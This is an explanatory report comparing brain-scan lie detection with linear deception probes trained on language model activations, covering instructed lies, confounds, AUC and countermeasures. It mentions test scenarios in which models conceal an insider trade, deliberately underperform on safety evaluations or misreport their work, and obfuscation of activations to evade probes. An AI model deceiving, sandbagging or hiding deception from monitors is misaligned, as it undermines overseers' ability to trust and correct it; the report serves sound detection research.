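# Lie detection from brain scans and from AI activations: instructed lies, countermeasures and real deception

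## Lie detectors that read brains and models

Lie detection is the attempt to judge from measurements whether a speaker is lying. The best-known instrument, the polygraph, records signs of bodily arousal such as sweating and changes in breathing. In the early 2000s neuroscientists began to look for signs of lying in brain scans, mostly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), and in 2006 two companies, No Lie MRI and Cephos, began selling such tests. AI researchers have since built something similar for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They record the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text and train a small classifier, called a deception probe, to score those numbers for deception.

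Researchers who study brain scans and those who study model activations both hope to detect lying more directly than outward signs allow. A polygraph measures arousal, which may be as high in an honest suspect as in a guilty one. Farah, Hutchinson and colleagues (2014) point out in *fMRI Lie Detection* that brain activity during a lie also reflects thinking, so a scan might in principle detect the act of deceiving itself. With language models, the text alone can be useless for detecting lies. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) compared two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal. Only one had the goal, so the same denial was a lie in one transcript and honest in the other.

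To train or test a detector, researchers need to know independently which answers are lies. This knowledge is called the ground truth, and the simplest way to get it is to tell a person or model to lie. An instructed lie is a false answer given on instructions from an experimenter or in a prompt. An unprompted lie is a false answer that a person or model gives without being told to, though they may have a motive. Most fMRI studies rely on instructed lies, and many deception probes are trained on models instructed to deceive.

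Instructed lies may not really be lies. According to *fMRI and Lie Detection* (2016), a brief for lawyers by the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience, many researchers think that a volunteer who is following instructions is not lying. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise the same doubt about a model that plays a deceiver on request, in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*.

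### From blood oxygen to a classifier

Active nerve cells use oxygen, and the blood supply responds. An fMRI scanner detects the resulting change in the ratio of oxygenated to deoxygenated blood, called the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal, so it measures brain activity only indirectly. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* (Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen, 2013) puts the delay between the activity and the change in oxygen at one to two seconds, and the spatial precision at a few millimetres. Factors unrelated to thought also alter the signal, and the MacArthur Network lists age, blood vessel capacity and medication. Head movement degrades the image.

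Farah and colleagues describe an early study with the usual design. The researchers gave each volunteer two playing cards and told them to deny having one and admit having the other. The volunteers then viewed a series of cards in the scanner, and the researchers compared brain activity on the lie trials with activity on the truth trials.

For each voxel, a small cube of the scanned brain, researchers subtract the signal during truths from the signal during lies, a comparison written as "Lie > Truth". The voxels with a clearly stronger signal during lies are usually in parts of the frontal and parietal lobes. The reverse comparison, "Truth > Lie", usually finds nothing. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen report that most neuroscientists infer that lying takes extra effort, possibly because the liar has to hold back the true answer or invent a plausible one.

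A brain map averaged over a group of volunteers cannot show whether a particular person lied, so researchers train a classifier to do this. *Feature selection for fMRI-based deception detection* (Jin, Strasburger and colleagues, 2009) describes the standard set-up. The inputs are the signals in the voxels, each image is labelled "lie" or "truth", and an algorithm searches for the rule that best separates the two. One image can have hundreds of thousands of voxels. With so many inputs, a classifier easily fits chance patterns in the training scans and then fails on new ones, which is called overfitting. To find out whether the pattern carries over from one brain to another, researchers need to test the classifier on people whose scans were not used in training.

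### From activations to a score

Researchers can measure a language model's activity directly, because the computer that runs the model can copy out every number. The software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. Most deception probes use activations from the "residual stream", the running list that each layer reads and adds to.

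Call the list for one token at one layer *h*. A linear probe consists of a list *w*, with one weight for every number in *h*, and a constant *b*. Its output is

score = *w*·*h* + *b*

where *w*·*h* means: multiply each activation by its weight and add up the products. Suppose that a model had only three activations, with *h* = (2, 0, −1), and that the probe had *w* = (0.5, 0.3, −1) and *b* = −0.5. The score would be 1 + 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the probe flags the text as deceptive. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−score), converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1; here 1.5 becomes 0.82. Training by logistic regression means choosing *w* and *b* so that this probability comes out high for the examples labelled deceptive and low for the ones labelled honest.

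Only the labelled examples make a probe a deception probe, so what it detects depends heavily on how researchers produce them. The formula itself does not refer to deception. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) uses the same equation to predict only whether a model is about to answer "True" or "False".

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a common method for training a probe to detect deception. They feed the model the same short factual statement twice, for instance about the blue whale, as if the model had written it. The statement follows a prompt to pretend to be an honest person in one case and a deceptive person in the other, so only the instruction differs. They record the activations at each token of the statement except the last five, to keep the probe from simply learning whether the finished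 sentence is true. A logistic regression then learns to predict from these activations which prompt preceded the statement.

A long answer yields many token scores, which researchers have to combine. Natarajan and colleagues average them. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) take the highest token score in *AgentDecept*, a study of AI agents that misreport their own work, so a single suspicious passage can be enough to flag a whole transcript.

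Probing came to AI from brain research. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, trace it to neuroscience papers of the 2000s and say machine-learning groups took it up around 2016. Under their definition, which covers both fields, a researcher records a system's activity in response to a set of stimuli and finds the best mapping between that activity and some feature defined independently of the system. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, call their procedure for reading concepts such as honesty out of a language model a "scan" and liken its steps to those of neuroimaging.

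| Step | Brain scan | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Produce labelled examples | Volunteers lie and tell the truth on cue | The model processes statements under deceptive and honest prompts |
| Record activity | BOLD signal in each voxel | Activations at a chosen layer and token |
| Fit a rule | Subtraction, then a classifier on the voxels | Logistic regression on the activations |
| Test the rule | Scans of people left out of the training | Text left out of the training, often of another kind |

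Lie detectors for brains and for models can even use the same fitting method, logistic regression, which one of the fMRI studies that Farah and colleagues review used to tell lie trials from truth trials. The recording differs far more, because a researcher can run a model on the same text as often as she likes and read the activations exactly, while a brain scan requires a person to keep still and cooperate.

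Both methods are also limited to finding correlations. A classifier can detect a feature in a system's activity even if the system does not use that feature. Ivanova and colleagues cite an experiment in which probes could decode a property that researchers had inserted at random into half of the inputs. A deception probe may likewise have detected something that merely accompanies the instruction to deceive.

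### Lying and recognising

The playing-card study compares lies with truths, and so do deception probes. Research on people has a second main design, the concealed information test, which looks for recognition. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* (Ben-Shakhar, 2012) explains it. Suppose a burglar took a gold watch and the police kept this detail secret. The examiner asks the suspect whether the stolen object was a diamond ring, a necklace, a gold watch and so on, and measures the response to each. The watch is the key item and the others are comparison items. Researchers call them the "probe" and "irrelevants", but in this report "probe" always means the classifier that reads a model's activations.

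The test relies on the orienting response, the reflex that turns a person's attention to something significant. Someone who knows about the watch tends to respond more strongly to the word, whether the examiner measures sweating, brain waves or blood oxygen. Someone who does not know should respond most strongly to it only by chance. With five alternatives, the probability is one in five for a single question and about one in 15,600 for six independent questions in a row. If the details have not leaked, the examiner can limit the risk to innocent people in advance by asking enough questions.

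The test detects knowledge, or more exactly salience. A witness also knows about the watch, and so does anyone who read about it in the newspaper. Ben-Shakhar therefore holds that deception can only be inferred indirectly, and that the inference needs further investigation.

In an experiment by Hakun and colleagues that Farah's group recounts, three people each chose a number and then saw a series of numbers in the scanner. Parts of the frontal and parietal lobes responded more strongly to the chosen number when the subjects falsely denied choosing it, but also when they just looked at the numbers without answering. The stronger response may therefore come from recognizing the number rather than from lying. Many comparisons of lies with truths are open to the same explanation. In a mock theft, for example, the ring that a volunteer denies taking is also the object he handled and remembers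 best.

### Hits, false alarms and AUC

Since a detector produces scores, somebody has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as a lie. The hit rate is the share of lies that score above it. The false alarm rate is the share of honest cases that do. (Medical writers say "sensitivity" for the hit rate, and "specificity" for the share of honest cases that a test correctly clears.)

In an invented example, a detector scores six answers. The three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the three truths score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags two of the three lies and one of the three truths, so its hit rate is 67% and its false alarm rate is 33%. With the threshold at 0.65, it flags two lies and no truths. With the threshold at 0.35, it flags all three lies and one truth.

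The AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly picked lie scores higher than a randomly picked truth. The six answers make nine pairs of a lie and a truth. The lie scores higher in every pair except the one where the lie scores 0.4 and the truth 0.6, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

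A detector with a high AUC still needs a threshold for calling a statement a lie, and a threshold that works well on the training data may work less well on other data. In the hidden-goal comparison by Hollinsworth and colleagues, a nonlinear probe reached an AUC of 0.995. With the threshold fixed beforehand on data like its training data, the probe caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

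Whether such a rate is tolerable depends on how rare lies are. Farah and colleagues give an example using figures from a mock-crime study in which the detector caught every liar but also flagged 67% of the truthful people. If 100 honest people and one liar took that test, it would flag 68 of them, and the chance that any one of those 68 was the liar would be less than 1.5%. Even a test with a false alarm rate of 3% would flag about three honest people along with the liar.

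### Whether the result means what it seems to mean

An AUC measures one detector's performance on one set of cases. Two other ideas from the theory of testing help in judging how far that result applies to other cases.

Discriminant validity is how far a detector responds to deception itself rather than to things that accompany it. The silent viewers in the number experiment show the problem for fMRI, since memory and attention could account for a signal that looked like lying. Mental effort could also account for such a signal, and an honest answer to a painful question may take more effort than a well-rehearsed lie.

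Natarajan and colleagues note that earlier deception probes often flagged fiction writing and role-play. A direct check is to change something unrelated to honesty and see whether the probe's scores change. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) does this with honest and deceptive answers in eight styles, including pirate talk, slang and sarcasm. Such checks matter because researchers commonly validate a lie detector on datasets closely related to its training data, as the forum post *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?* observes.

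Ecological validity is how far a result from an artificial test holds in the situations the test is meant for. Laboratory subjects lie on request about things that matter little to them, whereas a defendant may have practised his story for months and may go to prison if he is not believed.

The concealed information test allows a rare comparison of laboratory and field results, though with bodily measures, not fMRI. Ben-Shakhar reports two studies of Israeli criminal cases in which the false alarm rates, 2% and 5%, were as low as in experiments, but the tests missed 42% and 20% of the guilty, far more than in the laboratory. Poor use of the test may explain some of these misses. Examiners asked only about two questions per suspect, and did so just after another polygraph procedure, which may have dulled the suspects' responses.

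The field comparison is harder for language models because ground truth is scarce. A false statement may be an honest mistake, so the label depends on what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore target "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes to be false, whether or not they are. They accept three kinds of evidence for a belief: the fact appears in the preceding text, the model affirms it once they remove the pressure to lie, or its training required it to learn the fact. Smith and colleagues are stricter and want examples of strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They argue that researchers do not yet have enough cases they can label with confidence. Without such cases, researchers cannot check whether a detector built on simpler lies also works on the dangerous ones.

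Studies of brains and models therefore need to test whether a detector trained on instructed lies also catches uninstructed ones, and whether it still works once the person or model adapts to it. People can adapt through countermeasures, which are physical or mental acts meant to make a detector fail. In one fMRI study, imperceptible finger and toe movements cut accuracy from 100% to 33%. The equivalent in a language model is obfuscation, a change in its activations that makes a probe miss ongoing deception.

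## Brain-scan studies in which people lie on instruction

*Brain Activity during Simulated Deception* (Langleben, Schroeder and colleagues, 2002) reports one of the earliest fMRI experiments on lying. Volunteers could keep $20 if they hid from a computer which playing card they had. Each volunteer chose one of three sealed envelopes, memorized the card inside and put it in a pocket. Unknown to the volunteers, all three envelopes held the five of clubs. In the scanner they saw a series of cards and pressed a button to say whether they had each one. They would forfeit the money if they lied about any card but their own. They therefore answered "no" to both the five of clubs, which was a lie, and the two of hearts, which was true.

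Averaged over the 18 people in the analysis, the signal was stronger for the five of clubs than for the two of hearts in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner side of the frontal lobes, and in the neighbouring superior frontal gyrus. The same was true of areas on the left side of the brain that control and sense movement. No region responded more strongly to the two of hearts. Langleben and colleagues inferred that telling the truth is the brain's baseline and that a liar has to suppress the truthful response. They did not train a classifier to judge individual volunteers.

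The volunteers had also memorized and hidden the five of clubs, whereas the two of hearts meant nothing to them. Langleben, Loughead and colleagues (2005) tried to remove this difference in *Telling the truth from lie in individual subjects with fast event-related fMRI*. They gave each of 26 male students an envelope with two cards, one to deny and one to admit, so that both mattered to him. The main analysis covered 22 of the students.

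When the researchers compared the lie card with an irrelevant card, they found differences in the usual frontal and parietal regions. When they compared it with the truth card, the other card from the envelope, they found little difference, and they show it only on a map without the usual correction for testing thousands of voxels at once. They also found a large area where the signal was stronger for the truth than for the lie, whereas most studies find none. The students took longer to tell the truth (806 milliseconds) than to lie (717), and half of them said they had deliberately concentrated on the truth card. At least in this task, lying does not seem to have been harder than telling the truth.

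### From group maps to individual answers

Langleben and colleagues then tried to classify single answers. They took the average signal in 19 small cubes of brain, placed around the peaks of the group maps, and fed it into a logistic regression. The model sorted lies from truths with 78% accuracy and an AUC of 0.85. But the group maps came from the same 22 students, so the cubes were placed where brain activity differed most between those students' lies and truths. Because this could inflate the accuracy, the researchers kept four more students aside to check the model and used resampling to estimate the overstatement.

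Davatzikos, Ruparel and colleagues (2005), in *Classifying spatial patterns of brain activity with machine learning methods*, reanalysed the scans of the 22 students with a different method. They divided the whole brain into 560 cubes, each 16 millimetres wide, without regard to where lies and truths differed. They then gave the average signal in every cube to a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, and used a version that allows the boundary to curve.

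The researchers tested the classifier in two ways. Each student contributed images from 24 lies and 24 truths, for a total of 1,056. In the first test, the researchers trained the classifier on a random 99% of the images and tested it on the rest. Over 30 repetitions, it classified 87.9% correctly. The second test was harder because the classifier had not been trained on any images from the student being tested. The researchers averaged each student's lies into one image and his truths into another, then trained the classifier on 21 students and tested it on the one left out. Accuracy was 88.6%, with a hit rate of 91% and a false alarm rate of 14%.

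The classifier recognized the lie images of 20 of the 22 participants and wrongly flagged the truth images of 3. The 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate runs from about 5% to 33%. The choice of classifier also mattered a great deal. A linear classifier applied to the single images was right 65.6% of the time, and the best single cube 63.1%. The support vector machine classified 99.3% of its training images correctly, which shows how easily it could fit its training data.

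The 78% and the 88% therefore come from two analyses of the same scans, and both share a flaw that Farah and colleagues point out in their review. The students had to press "yes" only for the truth card and "no" for the lie card and all the irrelevant ones, so each session had 24 "yes" answers and 216 "no" answers. A classifier could tell lies from truths just by telling a common button press from a rare one. The areas that responded more to the truth card include several that control and sense movement, which fits this explanation.

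Kozel and colleagues (2005) avoided the button problem with a mock theft. Volunteers took either a ring or a watch and put it in a locker. In the scanner they denied having taken either object, so one denial was a lie and the other was true. The researchers developed their method, which counts strongly responding voxels in selected regions, on 30 people and then applied it to 31 others. It identified the stolen object for 93% of the first group and 90% of the second, where guessing would give 50%. This is better evidence than the card studies offer, because the regions were chosen without using the second group's data. But when Kozel's group later used a mock crime to screen 36 people for another experiment, the method classified only 25 of them (69%) correctly.

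### The same recipe on other data

Jin and colleagues (2009) used the ring-or-watch scans to compare ways of selecting voxels for a classifier. According to *The effect of mental countermeasures on neuroimaging-based concealed information tests* (Hsu, Begliomini and colleagues, 2019), a support vector machine given all 65,166 grey-matter voxels got less than 60% right on people left out of the training, and averaging the voxels into 16-millimetre cubes, as Davatzikos's group had done, did not help. Accuracy rose only when Jin's group first selected a smaller set of informative voxels.

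The method that gave 88% accuracy failed on scans from which Kozel's group had obtained 90% with its own method. The task was different, so this failure does not refute the 88% figure. But it does show that an accuracy figure for fMRI lie detection is specific to the task, the group of people and the way the scans were processed.

Selecting voxels before training a classifier is reasonable, but it can inflate the measured accuracy if the selection uses the test scans. Among 65,166 voxels, about 65 would differ between lies and truths at the 0.001 significance level by chance alone. If researchers pick those 65 using everyone's scans and only then set one person aside for testing, the classifier will do well on that person's scans even if the voxels have nothing to do with lying, because those scans were used to pick the voxels. Researchers can avoid this by selecting voxels using only the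 people in the training set, or by taking regions from an earlier study.

Hsu and colleagues chose seven brain regions where an earlier concealed information test had found its strongest responses, then scanned 20 new people who were hiding a single-digit number. The AUC fell from 1 in the earlier study to 0.86 for the seven regions together, and ranged from 0.73 to 0.85 for each alone. Testing on new data may not explain the whole drop, since the scanner was weaker and a single digit means less to people than their date of birth, which the earlier study had used. Results also vary within studies. Hsu and colleagues cite one in which a whole-brain classifier reached an AUC of 0.98 in one comparison but 0.71 in another, which was not significantly better than chance. They suspect that quirks of small datasets partly explain this variation. Small groups are common in this field, and many of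 the experiments listed in *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* had 13 to 15 participants.

### A blind comparison with the polygraph

Langleben's group later compared fMRI with the polygraph in an experiment published in 2016. Each of 28 people secretly wrote down a number from 3 to 8, then denied having written it, once in the scanner and once on the polygraph. Three professional polygraph examiners judged the polygraph charts, and three neuroscientists judged the brain images. None of the neuroscientists had worked on deception before, and they got 15 minutes of training. All six judges had to name the hidden number, which a random guess would get right one time in six.

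Individual neuroscientists named the right number for 86% to 89% of the participants, and individual polygraph examiners for 68% to 71%. A majority of the three neuroscientists identified 24 of the 28 numbers from fMRI, and a majority of the three examiners identified 20 from the polygraph. Both majorities chose the same number in 17 cases, and they were right in all 17.

This design usefully kept the experts from tuning their method to the answers. But they knew that everyone was hiding a number, so they never had to decide whether a person was lying at all. The 97% specificity for fMRI is the share of numbers not being hidden that the experts correctly passed over, so it does not mean a false alarm rate of 3% among honest people. An expert who names the wrong number makes one false alarm but correctly passes over four others, so pure guessing would score 83%. Participants also had nothing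 to fear from being caught, which may have put the polygraph at a disadvantage, since it records arousal. No Lie MRI funded part of the work.

The other experiments also don't directly estimate how often a method would wrongly identify someone as a liar. Every volunteer in them lied at some point, so the results in the table show how well a method distinguishes a person's lies from the same person's true statements.

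| Study | Task | People | How accuracy was tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langleben and colleagues, 2002 | Deny one hidden card | 18 | Not tested | Group difference only |
| Langleben and colleagues, 2005 | Deny one card, admit another | 22 | Regions chosen from the same people's scans | 78%, AUC 0.85 |
| Davatzikos and colleagues, 2005 | Same scans | 22 | One person left out at a time | 88.6% |
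| Kozel and colleagues, 2005 | Deny taking a ring and a watch | 30, then 31 | Second group of people | 93%, then 90% |
| Jin and colleagues, 2009 | Scans from the ring-or-watch task | Not stated by Hsu's group | People left out of training, all voxels | Under 60% |
| Langleben's group, 2016 | Deny a secret number | 28 | Experts who did not know the number | 86% by majority (polygraph 71%) |

### What else activates these regions

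Although accuracy varies, the brain activity maps from different laboratories resemble one another. Farah and colleagues pooled 28 comparisons of lies with truths from 23 fMRI studies to test whether the reported peaks of activity clustered more than expected by chance. The peaks clustered in the upper and lower outer parts of the prefrontal cortex, the inner surface of the frontal lobes, the inferior parietal lobule towards the back of the brain, and the anterior insula, a fold beneath the frontal lobe. But no region was active in all or even nearly all of the studies.

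Hsu and colleagues review evidence that all these regions are also active during mental processes other than lying. The lower outer prefrontal cortex and the insula respond when something relevant catches a person's attention and when people hold back a movement. The same part of the prefrontal cortex is active when people retrieve a memory. Parts of the inner frontal surface respond when two possible answers conflict, and the right parietal region responds when attention shifts. A hidden card or number could trigger all these processes at once, because it appears rarely, the volunteer remembers it, and he must answer "no" when the true answer is "yes".

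Farah's group describes an experiment by Gamer and colleagues that separated the effect of memory from that of lying. Volunteers memorized a banknote and a playing card. In the scanner, they saw these and other items and pressed a button each time one appeared, without answering questions or lying. The memorized items produced a stronger signal in the same prefrontal and insular areas that lie studies report. *Towards clinical trials of lie detection with fMRI*, by Hakun, Ruparel and colleagues, reports a consistent result from three people who silently viewed numbers.

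Researchers have not settled which mental process contributes most to the brain activity seen during instructed lies. Hsu and colleagues describe one study that tried to remove the conflict between answers and attributed the remaining prefrontal activity to memory, and later work that pointed to conflict instead. A more powerful classifier cannot separate lying from memory if lies and remembered objects always occur together in the training scans.

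### Whether an instructed lie is a lie

Telling people when to lie lets researchers know which answers are lies, which *Historical Techniques of Lie Detection* treats as the most important point. It also lets them control the rest of the session. In *Sex, Lies and fMRI*, people answered 120 questions, half personal and half general, and had to lie on half of each kind. "Yes" and "no" were required equally often, which rules out the button problem of the two-card task. A cue to lie or tell the truth appeared two seconds before each question, and questions were separated by pauses of 8 to 12 seconds. The blood-oxygen signal is slow and noisy, so researchers need many well-spaced repetitions of each kind of answer, and people who choose for themselves when to lie may do so only twice in a session or not at all.

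A volunteer who lies on instruction may not be deceiving anybody. Langleben and colleagues cite one definition of deception as an intentional effort to create a false belief in someone who does not know the truth. A student who denies having the five of clubs on a researcher's instruction creates no false belief in that researcher. He is cooperating with the study and would break its rules by telling the truth.

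Langleben and colleagues conceded in 2002 that the investigator endorses an instructed lie and that the volunteer may see nothing immoral in it. They argued that it still fits Augustine's definition of deception, which is intentionally denying what one holds to be true, and that the volunteer still has to withhold the true answer. They saw the lack of guilt and anxiety as an advantage, because these vary from person to person and they wanted a sign of deception that did not depend on them.

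Some experiments also give the volunteer someone to deceive. In the two-card study, one researcher told the student to lie, and another, who pretended not to know this, told him to answer truthfully. Hsu and colleagues told their volunteers that the main experimenter did not know the secret number and would try to find it from their brain images. She did know it, but interviews afterwards showed that the volunteers had all believed the story. These designs answer the objection that nobody is deceived. However, the volunteer still has another researcher's permission to lie, and Langleben and colleagues say that their own task largely lacked choice, risk and emotion, among other things.

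The reply about withholding the truth has two weaknesses. It assumes that the true answer comes first and the liar must hold it back, which *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* describes as a basic assumption of several lie-detection methods. This may not hold for a practised lie. Farah and colleagues cite an early fMRI study in which memorized lies produced a weaker signal than unpractised ones in every region linked to deception except one associated with memory retrieval. People also have to hold back an answer when they aren't lying, such as in a game of saying "yes" for "no".

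An experiment can separate deceiving from saying false things on instruction by including a condition in which people invert their answers without trying to deceive. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Decoding the processing of lying using functional connectivity MRI*, had 32 people answer questions truthfully, inversely or deceitfully. Comparing the inverse and deceitful answers can show whether deceiving adds anything to the brain's response. The playing-card and ring-or-watch experiments had no inverse condition, so their classifiers could have reached the same accuracy by detecting only the effort of following an awkward rule.

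## Probes trained on models that are told to lie

The standard training data for deception probes also lack an inverse condition. Much of the 2026 work builds on a probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained it on activations from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight Meta model, recorded while the model was under instructions to be honest or dishonest. They then tested whether the probe also recognised deception in more realistic scenarios.

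### Building and testing the probe

Goldowsky-Dill's group trained a probe to tell apart two copies of the same short statement, one following an instruction to be honest and the other an instruction to be dishonest. Natarajan and colleagues later adopted this method. Goldowsky-Dill's group used only true facts and wrote them into the model's reply themselves (prefilling), so strictly speaking the training data contain no lies. They hoped to capture the intention to deceive, which could show up in the activations before the model produces anything false.

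The logistic regression treats every token as a separate example. Each token has thousands of activations and there may be only a few hundred facts, so the fitting procedure penalizes large weights to limit overfitting. The researchers score a new reply by averaging the probe's output over its tokens.

Choosing the layer takes data beyond the training examples. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, rebuilt the probe and first used their usual rule, which is to choose the earliest layer with the best AUC on held-out training examples. This gave layer 4 of 80, apparently because the two instructions are so easy to tell apart that the first few layers are enough. They then roughly followed Goldowsky-Dill's group and chose the layer where the probe worked best on separate role-play scenarios involving deception, which was layer 22.

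Finally, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the probe's threshold so that it would flag 1% of replies in ordinary chats unrelated to deception.

The test scenarios included a simulated stock trader that conceals an insider trade, a model that deliberately does badly on safety evaluations, and role-plays in which a character has a reason to deceive someone. The probe's AUC was between 0.96 and 0.999, and at the chosen threshold it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies.

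These are high figures for a probe trained on true facts and a one-line instruction, but the false alarm rate of 1% applies only to ordinary chat. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that the probe responds partly to whether a scenario is about deception, not just to whether the reply is deceptive, and it sometimes flagged completely honest replies. The false alarm rate could therefore be much higher than 1% when an honest trader answers questions about an insider trade. Averaging over tokens can also cause errors, for instance when one lying sentence in a long honest reply barely changes the average score. Goldowsky-Dill's group concluded that such probes were promising but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

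Goldowsky-Dill's group noted that small changes, such as using a different layer, could change the hit rate at this threshold a lot. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) re-implemented the method in *Did you lie?* and could reproduce the reported performance only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The method as described averages the token scores in each harmless reply and sets the threshold so that 1% of these averages exceed it. The code instead pools the tokens from all these replies and sets the threshold so that 1% of token scores exceed it. Single-token scores usually vary more than reply averages, so the two thresholds will generally differ, and with the code's threshold the probe may flag more or fewer than 1% of harmless replies.

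### A probe with two features

A probe can classify its training data perfectly and still fail to detect lies. Suppose an activation has only two features. The first is 1 if the model is lying and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if someone told the model to deceive and 0 otherwise. A perfectly obedient model lies exactly when told to, so the training data contain only (0, 0), labelled honest, and (1, 1), labelled deceptive.

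A probe with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 gives these examples scores of 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies all of them correctly. A probe with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 would do equally well, although it would mostly measure lying, while the first probe mostly measures the instruction. The training labels give no reason to prefer one over the other. The difference appears only in cases that were not in the training data:

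| Case | Lying | Told to deceive | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honest answer (in training) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Honest, correct |
| Instructed lie (in training) | 1 | 1 | 1 | Deceptive, correct |
| Unprompted lie | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | Honest, a miss |
| Honest answer despite a deceptive instruction | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | Deceptive, a false alarm |

The penalty on large weights can produce this split because it favours whichever feature is stronger in the activations. Suppose the model represents lying with a value of 1 and the instruction with a value of 2, so that deceptive examples are (1, 2). Many pairs of weights give such an example a score of 1, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is 0.2 and 0.4. Lying then contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 to the score, and the instruction contributes 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, which is four times as much even though its value is only twice as large.

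Prefilled true facts make the problem worse. If the model isn't lying in either copy, the first feature is always 0, so the penalty drives its weight to 0. Such a probe can catch unprompted lies only if the model represents an intention to deceive in much the same way whether or not it has been asked to deceive.

In the invented example, adding the two missing cases to the training data would force the probe to distinguish lying from being told to lie. To classify all four cases correctly, the probe would need a weight above 0.5 for lying and below 0.5 for the instruction.

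### When the instruction and the lie come apart

In real data, the overlap between the two labels depends on how obedient the model is. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, derives a formula for it from a simple game. The model knows a secret number, 0 or 1, and a rival asks for it. Half of the trials come with an honest instruction and half with a deceptive one. If *a* is the share of honest-instruction trials in which the model lies, and *b* is the same share for deceptive instructions, the labels "told to deceive" and "lied" agree in

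½ × [(1 − *a*) + *b*]

of all trials. Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, obeyed both instructions every time under the default wording. The labels then agreed completely, and no analysis of those trials could have shown which of the two a probe had learned. Llama 3.1 8B lied in 12% of trials when told to be honest and in 69% when told to deceive, so the labels agreed in 78.5% of trials.

A model that sometimes disobeys instructions to lie is more useful for checking a probe, because it also gives honest answers under those instructions. Jayabahu trained each probe to recognise the deceptive instruction in four wordings, then tested on the fifth whether the model's lies scored higher than its honest answers, using only trials with a deceptive instruction. Two of the five wordings produced at least 25 lies and 25 honest answers. One probe had an AUC of 0.607, slightly better than chance.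 The other had an AUC of 0.080, which means it nearly always gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies. The evidence is limited because the samples were small and the game used one-token answers, but it does compare lies with honest answers under a deceptive instruction, two cases that instructed training data usually omit or fail to distinguish.

Jayabahu also tried a version with prefilled replies that did not mention the secret number, so none could be false. Probes still detected the deceptive instruction, with AUCs of 0.989 to 1.000 when the test trials resembled the training trials and 0.66 to 0.95 when both the trials and the wordings were new. A probe can therefore score highly on held-out instruction pairs even when none of the replies is a lie.

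Von Klinski and colleagues ran a larger test in which they told three models to adopt personas, such as a staunch conspiracy theorist or a medieval physician, and asked questions that the persona would answer falsely. They also collected the correct answers each model gave as an ordinary assistant. They counted the persona's false answers as lies because those answers contradicted the model's default ones. Whether role-play counts as lying is debatable, but this method lets the researchers know which answers the model would normally reject.

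On Llama 3.3 70B, the rebuilt Goldowsky-Dill probe separated false answers from true ones with an AUC of 0.862. But every false answer in this comparison followed a persona prompt, and every true answer followed the ordinary assistant prompt. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same persona prompt, the AUC dropped to 0.438, slightly worse than guessing.

Another of their tests involved no persona. In one example, the researchers asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets and prefilled either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The Goldowsky-Dill probe had an AUC of 0.170, so it rated the correct answer as more deceptive in 83% of comparisons. Seven of the eight earlier probes in the study scored below 0.5 on this test. The eighth reached 0.956, but its direction was reversed on several other tests,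 so this score is weak evidence that it detects lies. Many probes seem to have learned to associate dishonesty with breaking instructions, possibly because companies train chat models to be honest and lying breaks that rule.

Goldowsky-Dill's group also trained a probe on short role-plays in which a character has a reason to lie or to tell the truth. In von Klinski's tests, this probe did better than the instruction-pair probe. Its AUC was 0.819 when both answers followed the same persona prompt and 0.393 in the bracket test. Varying the situation seems to have helped, but it did not remove the problem.

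Von Klinski and colleagues therefore built training data containing all four cases from the invented example. They prefilled true and false statements after a plain request to state a fact. They also told the model to answer yes-or-no questions incorrectly, prefilled both the right and the wrong answer, and labelled each answer by whether it was factually correct. The resulting probe had an AUC of 1.000 in the bracket test, which is unsurprising because they designed the training data to break the link with obedience. Its AUC of 0.976 with the shared persona prompt is more informative, since the training data contained no personas. Other confounders probably remain. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe scored almost perfectly on the bracket test and two similar tests, but its AUC with the shared persona prompt was only 0.171.

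### The choice of instructions

The performance of a probe trained on the contrast between two instructions should depend heavily on their wording. Natarajan and colleagues trained about 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the selection of tokens, and measured how much of the variation in AUC each choice explained. The instruction pair explained 70.6%, the layer 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the selection of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%.

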